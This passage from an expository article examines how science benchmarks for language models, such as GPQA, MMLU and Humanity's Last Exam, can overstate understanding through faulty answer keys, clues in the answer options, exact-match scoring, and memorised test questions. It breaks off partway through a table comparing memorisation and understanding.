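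LitQA2, which the research organisation FutureHouse built in 2024, goes further by making the system find the relevant paper among millions. Its 248 multiple-choice biology questions are written so that each answer appears in the body of a research paper but not in its abstract. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski and colleagues reported that their search agent, PaperQA2, answered 66.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.7% for biology researchers who could use the internet. Of the questions each chose to answer, the agent got 85.2% right and the researchers 73.8%. PaperQA2 dates from 2024, and newer systems should do better.

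Suppose we apply the three levels of difficulty to the tellurium paragraph:

- A span question asks which elements form in significant amounts during burn-up. One sentence answers it.
- A question in the style of LitQA2 asks what value a particular experiment found for the stability of a tellurium compound. The model has to find the paper and the right table, but it can still answer by copying.
- A question across several papers gives two laboratories' conflicting values and asks which an engineer should use. The model has to compare samples, temperatures and methods, and decide whether the experiments really disagree or measured different things.

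Only the conflicting values require much domain understanding, and they are also the hardest to turn into a question with a fixed answer. Skarlinski and colleagues tried a related task outside LitQA2, using their agent to look for claims in biology papers that other papers contradicted. It found an average of 2.34 per paper, and human experts agreed with 70% of those they checked. There were no reference answers, so the marking depended on people who knew the field.

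## Questions taken from or modelled on exams

Exams offer an easier way to test more than retrieval, because examiners have already chosen the questions, settled the answers and set the difficulty. A benchmark maker therefore needs no panel of specialists to mark the results. Over the past decade, benchmark makers have moved from tests for schoolchildren to questions that only specialists can answer, mostly because models had mastered the easier levels.

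### From school science to Humanity's Last Exam

School examiners wrote the questions in ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, for standardised tests. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, suspected that simple programs could answer many of them, and tried two. One searched web text for a sentence resembling the question combined with each option. The other picked the option whose words occurred unusually often near the question's words. Both correctly answered that a barometer measures air pressure, but failed on a question about which property of a mineral a person can determine by sight. The answer is lustre, but web pages don't phrase it that way, and "mineral" occurs more often with "hardness". At least one program was right on two-thirds of the questions, and the remaining 2,590 became ARC's Challenge Set. Even these may partly test recall.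 Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, found that a collection of science sentences released with ARC often contained text supporting the answer, although simple searches missed it.

In *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017) built SciQ by paying crowdworkers to write questions about textbook paragraphs, while a program trained on real exams suggested wrong options. One question is about the least dangerous kind of radioactive decay, and the reference answer is alpha decay, as the source paragraph states outright. A radiation specialist would object that alpha particles are the least dangerous outside the body, because skin stops them, but among the most dangerous once someone has inhaled the source. A model can get the question right by repeating the textbook's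 claim, without knowing that it holds only for sources outside the body.

Students collected MMLU's multiple-choice questions from free websites (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools use for admissions, and for the US medical licensing exam. *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) takes its problems from ten college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Each answer is a single number rather than a choice from a list of options.

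The two hardest sets contain questions that specialists wrote for them. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) covers biology, physics and chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam covers more than a hundred subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) offered $500,000 in prizes for its questions and accepted only those that leading models failed.

| Benchmark | Items | Who wrote them | Level | Main check |
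|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 7,787 | School examiners | Ages 8 to 13 | Two simple programs separated easy questions from hard ones |
| SciQ | 13,679 | Crowdworkers, from 28 textbooks | School to introductory college | A filter removed unsuitable paragraphs |
| MMLU | 15,908 | Mostly writers of exams and textbooks | School to professional | Poorly documented |
| SciBench | 869 | Textbook authors | College | Annotators checked the transcription |
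| GPQA | 448 | Specialists in three sciences | Graduate | Experts and skilled non-experts tried the questions |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Nearly 1,000 specialists | Graduate and research | Models had to fail, then people reviewed the question |

### What GPQA's test with web access rules out

GPQA's makers gave the questions to skilled people from outside the relevant field and let them use the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that these non-experts spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question and answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later identified. The makers also selected 198 questions, called GPQA Diamond, that two experts had answered correctly and most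 non-experts had not.

This result partly answers the objection that benchmarks reward recall. Clever people with half an hour and a search engine would usually find an answer that is stated in one sentence online. They would quickly find the answer to NQuAD's question about cerium and tellurium. GPQA's questions must require something else, such as combining several facts or knowing which method applies.

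However, a person with a browser is a poor substitute for a model with a vast memory. In half an hour, a person can read perhaps 7,500 words, and someone who lacks the field's vocabulary may not know what to search for. A model may have learned from thousands of textbooks and papers, including worked solutions to similar problems. Part of the experts' advantage is also recall, since a chemist who recognises a reaction doesn't need to look it up. The test therefore shows that the questions require expertise, but not how much of that expertise is memory.

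### Why an exam says something about a student

An examiner uses a few dozen questions to judge how well a candidate understands a whole subject. Suppose a candidate has memorised the answers to a share m of all the questions the examiner might set, and can work out a share u of the rest. The expected score is then m + (1 − m)u. A student who has memorised 2% of the possible questions and can work out 70% of the others will score about 71%. A model that has memorised 60% and can work out only 25% of the others will score 70%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the score is a good estimate of u when limited memory keeps m small.

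The exam inference fails most clearly for a model trained on much of the written record, because nobody outside the developer can assume that m is small. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that people also learn from books, and that there is nothing improper about a model learning law from legal texts. That defends learning principles from texts, but it doesn't help an examiner tell whether a model has done so or has stored solutions to the questions.

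Examiners also assume a shared syllabus. Students on a physics course have attended the same lectures and laboratory classes, so examiners can test a sample of the course and infer something about the rest. They can also leave out what every student must have done to sit the exam, such as taking measurements. A model has not taken such a course, and it may know a lot about one topic and little about the next.

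Examiners also rely on experience of which abilities go together in people. Someone who passes college medicine can do arithmetic, so a medical exam need not test it. GPT-3, the largest model Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2020, scored 47.4% on college medicine and 29.9% on elementary mathematics. It could complete the mnemonic for the order of arithmetic operations, yet wrote that (1 + 1) × 2 is 3. Current models do elementary arithmetic well, but the example shows that a machine may lack a pattern examiners take for granted. Models have patterns of their own, such as the single underlying ability that Desai and colleagues found behind many scores. But experience with students can't show how far that ability carries over to a particular field.

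### Students who pass without understanding

People can also do well on exams without understanding the subject. In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of Newtonian mechanics that requires no calculation. One question describes a head-on collision between a large truck and a small car. Many students answer that the truck exerts the greater force. By Newton's third law the forces are equal, and the car's motion changes more because its mass is smaller.

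A concept inventory is a test whose wrong options are beliefs that students commonly hold. *Investigating Crowdsourcing to Generate Distractors for Multiple-Choice Assessments* (2019) describes one way to find them, by asking many people the question without options and collecting the wrong answers that recur. A wrong choice then points to a particular misconception, whereas choosing "zeta decay" on SciQ would reveal much less.

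Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, gave the Force Concept Inventory to his own students, who were doing well on ordinary problems. In *Peer Instruction* (1997), he recalls a student asking whether to answer according to what he had taught them or according to how she thought about such things. He later put two questions about electric circuits in one exam. The conventional one gave a circuit with two loops and asked for a current and a voltage. The conceptual one showed three identical bulbs in series and asked what happens when closing a switch lets the current bypass the third. (The third bulb goes out and the other two brighten.) Students did worse on the conceptual question, although the conventional one looks harder. Many had learned to write down and solve circuit equations without a working idea of what current does.

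Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser had found a related difference in 1981. They asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had taken one course in mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates mostly grouped problems by the objects they depicted, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped them by the principle used to solve them, such as conservation of energy, so a problem about a spring and one about an inclined plane could go in the same group.

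Chi and her colleagues took their problems from *Fundamentals of Physics*, and a later edition of the same textbook supplied 142 of SciBench's problems, more than any other physics book. A high score on unfamiliar problems is evidence that a model can choose the right principle, because solving them usually requires it. On familiar problems, a model may only need a procedure it associates with inclined planes. A test could distinguish choosing a principle from following a familiar procedure by keeping the picture and changing the principle, or by asking what effect a change would have before allowing any calculation.

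### How few questions concern one field

A general exam may also include few questions on a narrow field. MMLU has 57 subjects, each with at least 100 test questions, but none is nuclear engineering, plasma physics or hydrogeology. The subject closest to nuclear science is College Physics. About 9% of the questions on the GRE physics test cover specialised topics, which include nuclear and particle physics. If College Physics has a similar mix, perhaps five of every 100 questions concern the nucleus.

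If a model answers four of those five correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 38% to 96% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The model might therefore fail most questions about nuclear physics or hardly any. The five questions also make up less than 0.04% of MMLU's 14,079 test items, so a model could fail them all without any visible change in its overall score.

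Harder benchmarks have the same problem. If GPQA Diamond divided its 198 questions equally among three sciences, and physics had ten specialties of equal size, each specialty would have six or seven questions. For a model that got five out of seven right, the 95% confidence interval would be 36% to 92%. None of SciBench's ten textbooks is about nuclear or plasma physics. Mathematics accounts for 976 of the 2,158 text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam, according to *ReThinker* (2026). Phan and colleagues' list of the exam's most popular subjects includes chess and classical ballet but neither nuclear engineering nor plasma physics.

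A tester needs about 320 questions from the field to estimate a true accuracy near 70% to within five percentage points, assuming the questions are a random sample. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling, and questions that are free online are likely to favour what large introductory courses teach.

### Wrong answer keys

An exam score also depends on the key, the list of reference answers. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's subjects for unclear wording, wrong keys, and no correct option or several. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, so a flawless candidate might score only about 94%. Errors are concentrated in certain subjects, with rates of 57% in Virology and more than 20% in College Chemistry. Some errors arose when MMLU's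 makers copied questions from their sources. For example, when a chemistry question ran over several lines, part of it could become option A, pushing out option D.

Gema and colleagues report that such errors change the ranking of models. On Virology, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to first when they counted only sound questions. This overstates the change, because the first ranking covered dozens of models and the second only ten, with several tied for first. Only 43 of the sampled questions were sound, so each was worth more than two percentage points, and first place (93%) and fifth (91%) differed by a single question. The evidence that errors lowered scores is much stronger. All ten models scored between 55% and 60% on the original Virology questions and between 86% and 93% on the sound ones.

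Exams written for people also have errors in their answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two such errors among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam by checking the questions on which almost every model was marked wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam has more serious problems. In July 2025 FutureHouse, the maker of LitQA2, published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18%. The disagreement rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which they say is close to FutureHouse's method. They estimate a rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. They argue that a single reviewer may not know an old paper or unpublished experiment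 that the answer rests on. This is a fair point about research-level questions, but it also means that users must take some answers on trust.

The question selection process probably raised the error rate. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models and went on to human reviewers. A question with a wrong answer key nearly always stumps a good model, because the model's correct answer is marked wrong. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys, they would number 3,500, or 27% of the 13,000. Reviewers then had to find these errors, but they were not expected to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

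Later audits were less favourable. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as released, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 1,143 had wrong answer keys, because the auditors also corrected faults in the worked solutions, which do not affect scoring. On the verified and revised questions, eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average.

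For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physicists to review questions in their own subfields. Of 202 text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists reviewed the 98 that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had failed on every attempt. They judged 86 of these defective and attributed the other failures to the grader (four) or the model (eight). At least 43% of the 202 questions were therefore defective by their standard, which counts a missing assumption as a defect if the answer depends on it.

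### Where leading models stand

GPT-4 answered 39% of GPQA Diamond correctly when the benchmark appeared. In November 2025 Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, and developers have released several stronger models since. A model at 92% misses about 16 of the 198 questions, and the margin of error is nearly four percentage points either way. Small differences between leading models therefore mean little. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them.

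Defective questions make Humanity's Last Exam look further from saturated than it is, at least in physics. The best score in Phan and colleagues' original tests was 13.4%, and Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, put the top of the public leaderboard at about 38%. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues reported 47.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the text-only physics questions, with tools such as a code interpreter, and 47.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When they excluded the 86 defective questions, the scores rose to 78.7% and 75.7%.

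Nearly all of that rise comes from the smaller total. GPT-5.6 Sol's 47.3% of 202 questions is about 96 correct answers, while 78.7% of 116 is about 91. If the physicists judged the 86 questions correctly, someone who answered every question correctly and never matched a faulty key would have scored 57% on the original set, so the model's 47.3% was much closer to the highest achievable score than it appeared. But the auditors looked for defects only among questions this model had failed, so any defective question it was marked as answering correctly remained in the set.

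The same audit's result on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in the theory of solids and liquids, is more persuasive. The physicists repaired faulty questions where they could and kept 49, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Dropping questions the model got wrong cannot explain much of this gain, because only one question was dropped.

Saturation shows that models can answer most questions of a given kind, which is a real achievement when doctoral students in the field get at least a quarter of them wrong. It reveals little about specialties with only a handful of questions. Phan and colleagues note that it also does not show that a model can do research. Ansari and colleagues also set agents built on GPT models to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents had not fully solved any of them by September 2026.

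### The case for hard questions

Defenders of exam-style benchmarks reply that hard questions written by experts can't be answered by recall alone, because they require several steps of reasoning. Wang and colleagues make this case for SciBench, whose problems require a model to retrieve an equation, apply it and calculate. One problem gives a glowing body at 298 K, about room temperature, and asks for the ratio of its energy output at a blue wavelength, λ₁ = 450 nm, to that at a red one, λ₂ = 700 nm. From Planck's law, the ratio is

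(λ₂/λ₁)⁵ × (e^(hc/λ₂kT) − 1) / (e^(hc/λ₁kT) − 1) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶

where h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light, k Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. GPT-4 wrote the correct formula and then miscalculated. When the researchers had it write a program for the arithmetic, it misplaced a wavelength and arrived at 3.95 × 10³³.

That second answer implies that an object at room temperature gives off vastly more blue light than red. Anyone who met de Regt's criterion for an intelligible theory, by recognising the law's consequences without calculation, would have rejected it. The wrong answer is therefore good evidence of a gap in understanding, but a correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding, because a program can produce 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ without checking whether the number makes sense. Mazur's students likewise carried out several steps of circuit analysis without understanding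 the circuit.

A question can also be difficult without requiring much reasoning. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Few people could answer it, but someone who had read the right anatomical paper could do so in one step. The submission rules explicitly allowed questions about highly specific topics, including trivia.

The defence is strongest for new, checked problems on which the obvious method fails. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol still got wrong in at least three of four attempts after the corrections. In one, a projectile explodes in flight, and the model calculated where the fragments would land from the motion of their centre of mass. The principle is correct, but it relates the fragments' positions at a single moment, and they can land at different times. The model did not account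 for this condition, and recognising such conditions is the part of domain understanding that the alpha-decay question in SciQ does not test. An exam question can therefore expose a failure to recognise the limits of a scientific model, if its writer built those limits into the problem and other experts checked the answer key.

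## Multiple-choice options and exact-match scoring

A score depends on the form of a question as well as its content. Most exam benchmarks give the model a short list of options, and a program checks which letter it picks. Others have the model write its own answer, called a free response, and a program compares the text with a reference answer. Both methods are fast and need no expert marker. But a model can pick the right option without the knowledge being tested, and text comparison can mark a correct answer wrong or give partial credit to a wrong one.

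### How options give away answers

NuclearQA asks how many neutrons an atom of uranium-238 contains and offers no options. Suppose an examiner added four: 92, 146, 238 and 330. The answer is 146, because the nucleus has 238 protons and neutrons in total and 92 of them are protons. A model could arrive at 146 without knowing all of this:

- It could guess, and be right one time in four.
- It could eliminate options. If it knows only that 238 is the total of protons and neutrons, it can reject 238 and 330 as too large and choose between the other two.
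- It could look for the odd one out. If three options are odd numbers and one is even, for example, a model may favour the even one.
- It could work backwards. Given the number of protons, it can add 92 to each option until it gets 238. It could even do without the question, since 92 and 238 point to uranium and 146 is the difference between them.

Working backwards also makes calculations easier, because substituting four numbers into an equation takes less skill than solving it.

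### Correcting for guessing

Testers can allow for random guessing with a simple formula. If a model knows a share c of the answers and guesses among k options on the rest, its expected score is p = c + (1 − c)/k. Solving for c gives

c = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

For a score of 70% on two-option questions, c, the share of answers the model knows, is (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50, or 40%. For the same score on four-option questions, it is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. A model that knows 40% of the answers would score 70% with two options but 55% with four, so raw scores from tests with different numbers of options are not comparable.

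The correction for guessing assumes that a model either identifies the right answer or picks at random from all the options. A model that always eliminates two wrong options out of four, then picks at random between the other two, will score 50% on average. The correction turns this into 33%, although the model never identifies the right answer without guessing. The correction also cannot change the order of models on a benchmark where every question has the same number of options, because it rescales all their scores in the same way.

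### Answering without the question

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested how much the options reveal by hiding the question. It used four open models (Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. Each model saw 5 to 25 solved examples and then only the options. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than a program that always picks the most common letter. Llama 2 did best on HellaSwag, scoring 58.5%, which was 33 percentage points above that program. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

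Balepur and colleagues then tested whether the models had memorised the answer letters. They showed the question with four identical options or with blank ones, and the models did hardly better than the simple program. They also asked Llama 2 to write a question that would fit the options and then answer it. In a sample of 43 ARC items where it chose the correct option and its question was answerable, 42% of its questions had the same meaning as the original. Reconstructing a hidden question takes some knowledge and reasoning, so a high score from the options alone is not always due to superficial cues.

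Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured the leak more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the correct option without the question and tested it on items it had not seen. The last column below applies the correction for guessing to their results:

| Benchmark | Options | Expected from guessing | Score from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
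|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned version of HellaSwag) | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (an expansion of GPQA) | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |

MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, which lowers the score expected from guessing. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and models shown only the options, without the question, score higher than on MMLU after correction for guessing. Adding options can therefore make it easier to pick the right answer without the question, even though it was meant to make this harder.

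These experiments show that the options contain clues, but a model that also sees the question may not use them. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone with the special training and 23% without it.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much newer models gain from elimination by merging the options of several questions on the same passage or topic. For GPQA, a model had to match five questions to a list of 20 options. A model that recognises the correct answer should still find it in the longer list, but one that had been rejecting three poor options now faces many more plausible ones. On GPQA, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.7% to 81.2% and the smaller Gemma 4 26B from 51.1% to 37.6%. On MMLU-Pro, they fell by 1.2 and 20.7 points respectively.

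The length of the list does not seem to cause the drops in score. In a control experiment on reading questions, Eltahir and colleagues filled an equally long list with answers to unrelated questions. Every text model did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice. The models answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the drops may be smaller in normal use. Even so, eliminating wrong options seems to explain little of the strongest model's score on MMLU-Pro but much of a weaker model's.

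### Letting the model write the answer

Removing the options removes these clues, but free responses then need grading. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a second model is given the question and used to check whether the response means the same thing as a reference answer. This is easier than judging a response without a reference answer.

The matching method was tested on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems whose answers a program can check by algebra. Agreement with that program was measured by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. A matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, which is hundreds of times larger, reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Multiple-choice results for the same problems reached only 0.26, mostly because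 the tested model picked the correct option for problems it could not solve without the options.

Chandak and colleagues compared the scoring methods with human marking on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Recent models used to check whether an answer matches the reference answer agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. When the questions were asked without answer options, scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best of the 2025 models they tested scored 60%.

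Part of such a fall could come from questions that make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" The researchers therefore kept only questions that both human markers considered specific enough and that had a single correct answer. This left 126 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and removed more than half of the questions examined across the two benchmarks. Questions with many good answers need a rubric instead of answer matching.

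### Taking away the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions, reasoning step by step.

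All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The other three each lost between 18 and 25 correct answers. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine has not changed. They take a drop to suggest that the model relies on familiar patterns.

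The fall shows that the original scores depended on having the correct answer among the options. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the altered question is a different task. Many medical questions ask for the most appropriate next step, and a model can answer by comparing the options. To choose "none", it has to decide that every listed step is wrong, which requires a standard for what counts as good enough. A doctor who was 60% sure of a diagnosis would pick it from a list, but might choose the second most likely one if the first were missing. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how far their scores would fall.

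The wording of the instructions also affects results. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions and allowed models to abstain. Among the questions it had answered correctly every time in their original form, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31% when the instructions mentioned only a penalty for wrong answers, but on 9% when they also explained that there might be no valid option. Most of its errors therefore came from assuming that one of the options had to be right. Even with the explanation, GPT-5 picked a wrong option on 10% of the questions it had reliably answered, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19%.

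In *CLEAR* (2026), Guo, Yan and colleagues varied the wording of the extra option on difficult clinical cases from a medical journal. When the correct diagnosis was missing, GPT-5.2 chose the extra option about half the time if it read "None of the above" but only a quarter of the time if it read "I don't know". The two phrases do not mean the same thing, since a model can be sure that three diagnoses are wrong. But the difference shows how much a result like that of Bedi and colleagues could depend on the option's wording.

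More recent models seem to do better on MedQA. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested four models on 100 questions:

| Model | Correct, original questions | Correct, right answer replaced by "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 94% |

Falls of 2 to 10 points are much smaller than most of those in the 2025 study. However, Afrasyab told the models that the answer might not be listed, and Kim and Jung found that this warning makes a large difference. The models also did worse on MedMCQA, another medical set, where they picked a wrong option on 25% to 41% of the altered questions.

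The problem is more obvious when models have to answer without written reasoning. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the same replacement in 2,382 medical questions under this condition. Accuracy fell for 21 of 23 model configurations. For Gemma 4 31B, it fell from 82.3% to 65.9%.

### How text comparison fails in science

Exact match avoids the problems with options, but it can reject correct answers. It works for a name or a whole number, but a scientific answer can take many correct forms. In the groundwater example, water moves at 4 × 10⁻⁶ m/s, or about 0.35 m per day. If the reference answer is in metres per second, exact match marks the daily figure wrong. It also rejects i = q/K as a statement of Darcy's law if the reference is q = K × i. A program that compares only the numbers would accept 0.35 m/s in place of 0.35 m per day,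 an error of a factor of 86,400.

Measures that give partial credit for overlap can reward serious mistakes. Acharya and colleagues report that if a question asked for the symbol for helium, traditional metrics would mark the answer "H" as a 50% match, although H is hydrogen. Comparing characters would give this score, since "H" is one of the two letters in "He". Exact match and whole-word comparison would both give no credit.

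Comparing whole words fails on longer answers. If the reference answer is "Flow is not proportional to the gradient" and a model leaves out "not", its answer means the opposite. But all six of its words occur in the seven-word reference, so its F1 score is 2 × 6/(6 + 7), or 0.92. A model that writes "Discharge no longer rises linearly with head loss" is right but scores zero, because its answer shares no words with the reference.

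The margin of error allowed in a numerical answer should depend on the quantity. Acharya and colleagues point out that 7 and 7.99 are both wrong as the atomic number of oxygen, which is exactly 8. An automatic marker that allowed a 1% error would accept 7.99, although an atom cannot have a fraction of a proton. For a measured quantity such as conductivity, the same margin might be too strict.

Scoring programs can solve some of these problems by converting units, testing whether two formulas are algebraically equivalent, and using a tolerance chosen for each question. They work best for answers that are numbers or formulas, while explanations need a marker that can judge meaning.

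### When multiple choice is good enough

The main advantage of multiple choice is that anyone who marks the same answers gets the same score, which doesn't depend on a judge that might be too lenient or favour its own model. In Afrasyab's separate test of free-text medical answers, the share of GPT-5.5's responses judged appropriate ranged from 64% to 86% depending on the judging model, and GPT-5.5 itself gave the highest figure. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer matching, because a model might learn to get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

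Multiple choice is not clearly cheaper than answer matching. Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models and found that answer matching cost no more, because the models wrote longer responses when given options. Reusing an existing multiple-choice set is still cheaper than writing new questions. Well-designed wrong options can also reveal particular misconceptions, as those in the Force Concept Inventory do.

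Inflated scores can still show which model is better if every model gains about the same amount from the options. The order changes when one model's lead is smaller than the extra points it gains from them. On a set of reading questions, Eltahir and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points, 76.6% to 73.1%. When they merged the options, gpt-oss-120b lost 20.4 points and Gemma lost 14.8, which put Gemma 2.1 points ahead.

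Such reversals were uncommon in their text benchmarks. The rank correlation between results with ordinary and merged options, where 1 means the models came in the same order, was between 0.87 and 0.97 for text and between 0.65 and 0.82 for questions about images and video. These figures probably overstate the agreement with free response, because a model given a merged list still chooses from options. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options, several of their 17 models changed rank significantly.

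Multiple choice is reasonable for separating models that are far apart but poor for choosing between close competitors. It can also make a large difference look small without changing the models' ranking. On one set of skin diagnoses in *ROUNDS* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored 100% and GPT-OSS-20B scored 94.9% with options. Without options, they scored 84.8% and 60.6%.

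## Memorised questions and tests that separate memory from understanding

Contamination can raise scores in every question format, since even a well-designed free-response question fails as a test if it appeared in the model's training data.

### Degrees of contamination

The plainest case is a test question copied exactly into the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched for such copies in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. One of the training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, although the developers had filtered their data to remove test questions. The developers have since corrected the error.

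A paraphrase changes the wording of an item but keeps its content. For example, "State the neutron number of the uranium isotope with mass number 238" is a paraphrase of NuclearQA's question about the neutrons in uranium-238. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. By this standard, the part of Olmo 3's data that they searched contained duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, another programming set. A translation can also be a duplicate, and *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) notes that comparing wording does not easily catch translated items.

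In the loosest case, the model was trained on the text that the question was based on. Whether this counts as contamination is debatable. A model that learned Darcy's law from a hydrology textbook learned it the way students do, and Hendrycks and colleagues defended learning from books on those grounds. But if the textbook also works through a problem with the same solution, the test is compromised because the model can repeat the steps.

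### Why nobody can certify a clean test

When the training data is public, a tester can search it for long strings of words that also occur in the benchmark. Developers use similar searches to filter out test items before training. These filters miss nearly all paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicates they had found, and none removed more than 6.5% of them.

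The training data of most leading models is secret, so outsiders have to look for traces of the test questions in the model's behaviour. *LastingBench* (2025) describes a method that compares a model's confidence on the original items with its confidence on newly written counterparts. Much higher confidence on the originals suggests that the model has seen them. Such signals are often weak. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which texts a model had seen were hard to tell apart from texts it had not, and in which small changes of wording changed the result. Later training can also hide the evidence, according to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025).

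*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that even when an item is found in the training data, it may not have affected the model's answer. A check that finds no test items in the training data also goes out of date. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) observes that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets. Developers may then collect those copies for the next model.

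### The risk in a narrow field

A small field often relies on a few standard textbooks. Their exercises reappear in lecture notes, solution manuals and exams, all of which may end up in training data. Benchmark writers need problems with reliable answers, so they are likely to take them from the same books or write similar ones from memory.

A small literature also limits what a model can memorise. Kandpal and colleagues found that models recall a fact poorly when few documents mention it, so a model probably remembers a field's classic exercises much better than the measurements in an obscure laboratory report. A benchmark built from textbook exercises is therefore more likely to overstate a model's understanding than one built from unpublished data.

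The emphasis of a literature also affects what models learn from it. *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* (2026) examined how models judge the stability of molecules from the positions of their atoms. The models had learned the concepts that chemists write about most, such as hydrogen bonding and the attraction between charges. They struggled with strain spread across a whole molecule, which chemists write about far less. GPT-6 Astra was a partial exception because it had learned to quantify one kind of strain, so the gap is not inherent in learning from text.

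### A simple model of a score

Multiple choice adds lucky guesses to the earlier formula for exam scores. If a model has memorised a share m of the items, can work out a share u of the rest, and guesses the others with a chance g of being right, its expected score is

score = m + (1 − m)[u + (1 − u)g]

With four options, g is 0.25. A model that has memorised 60% of the items and can work out 20% of the rest scores 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 76%. A model with the two shares reversed scores 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25), which is also 76%. New questions separate them:

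| | Mostly memory (m = 0.6, u = 0.2) | Mostly understanding (m = 0.2, u = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
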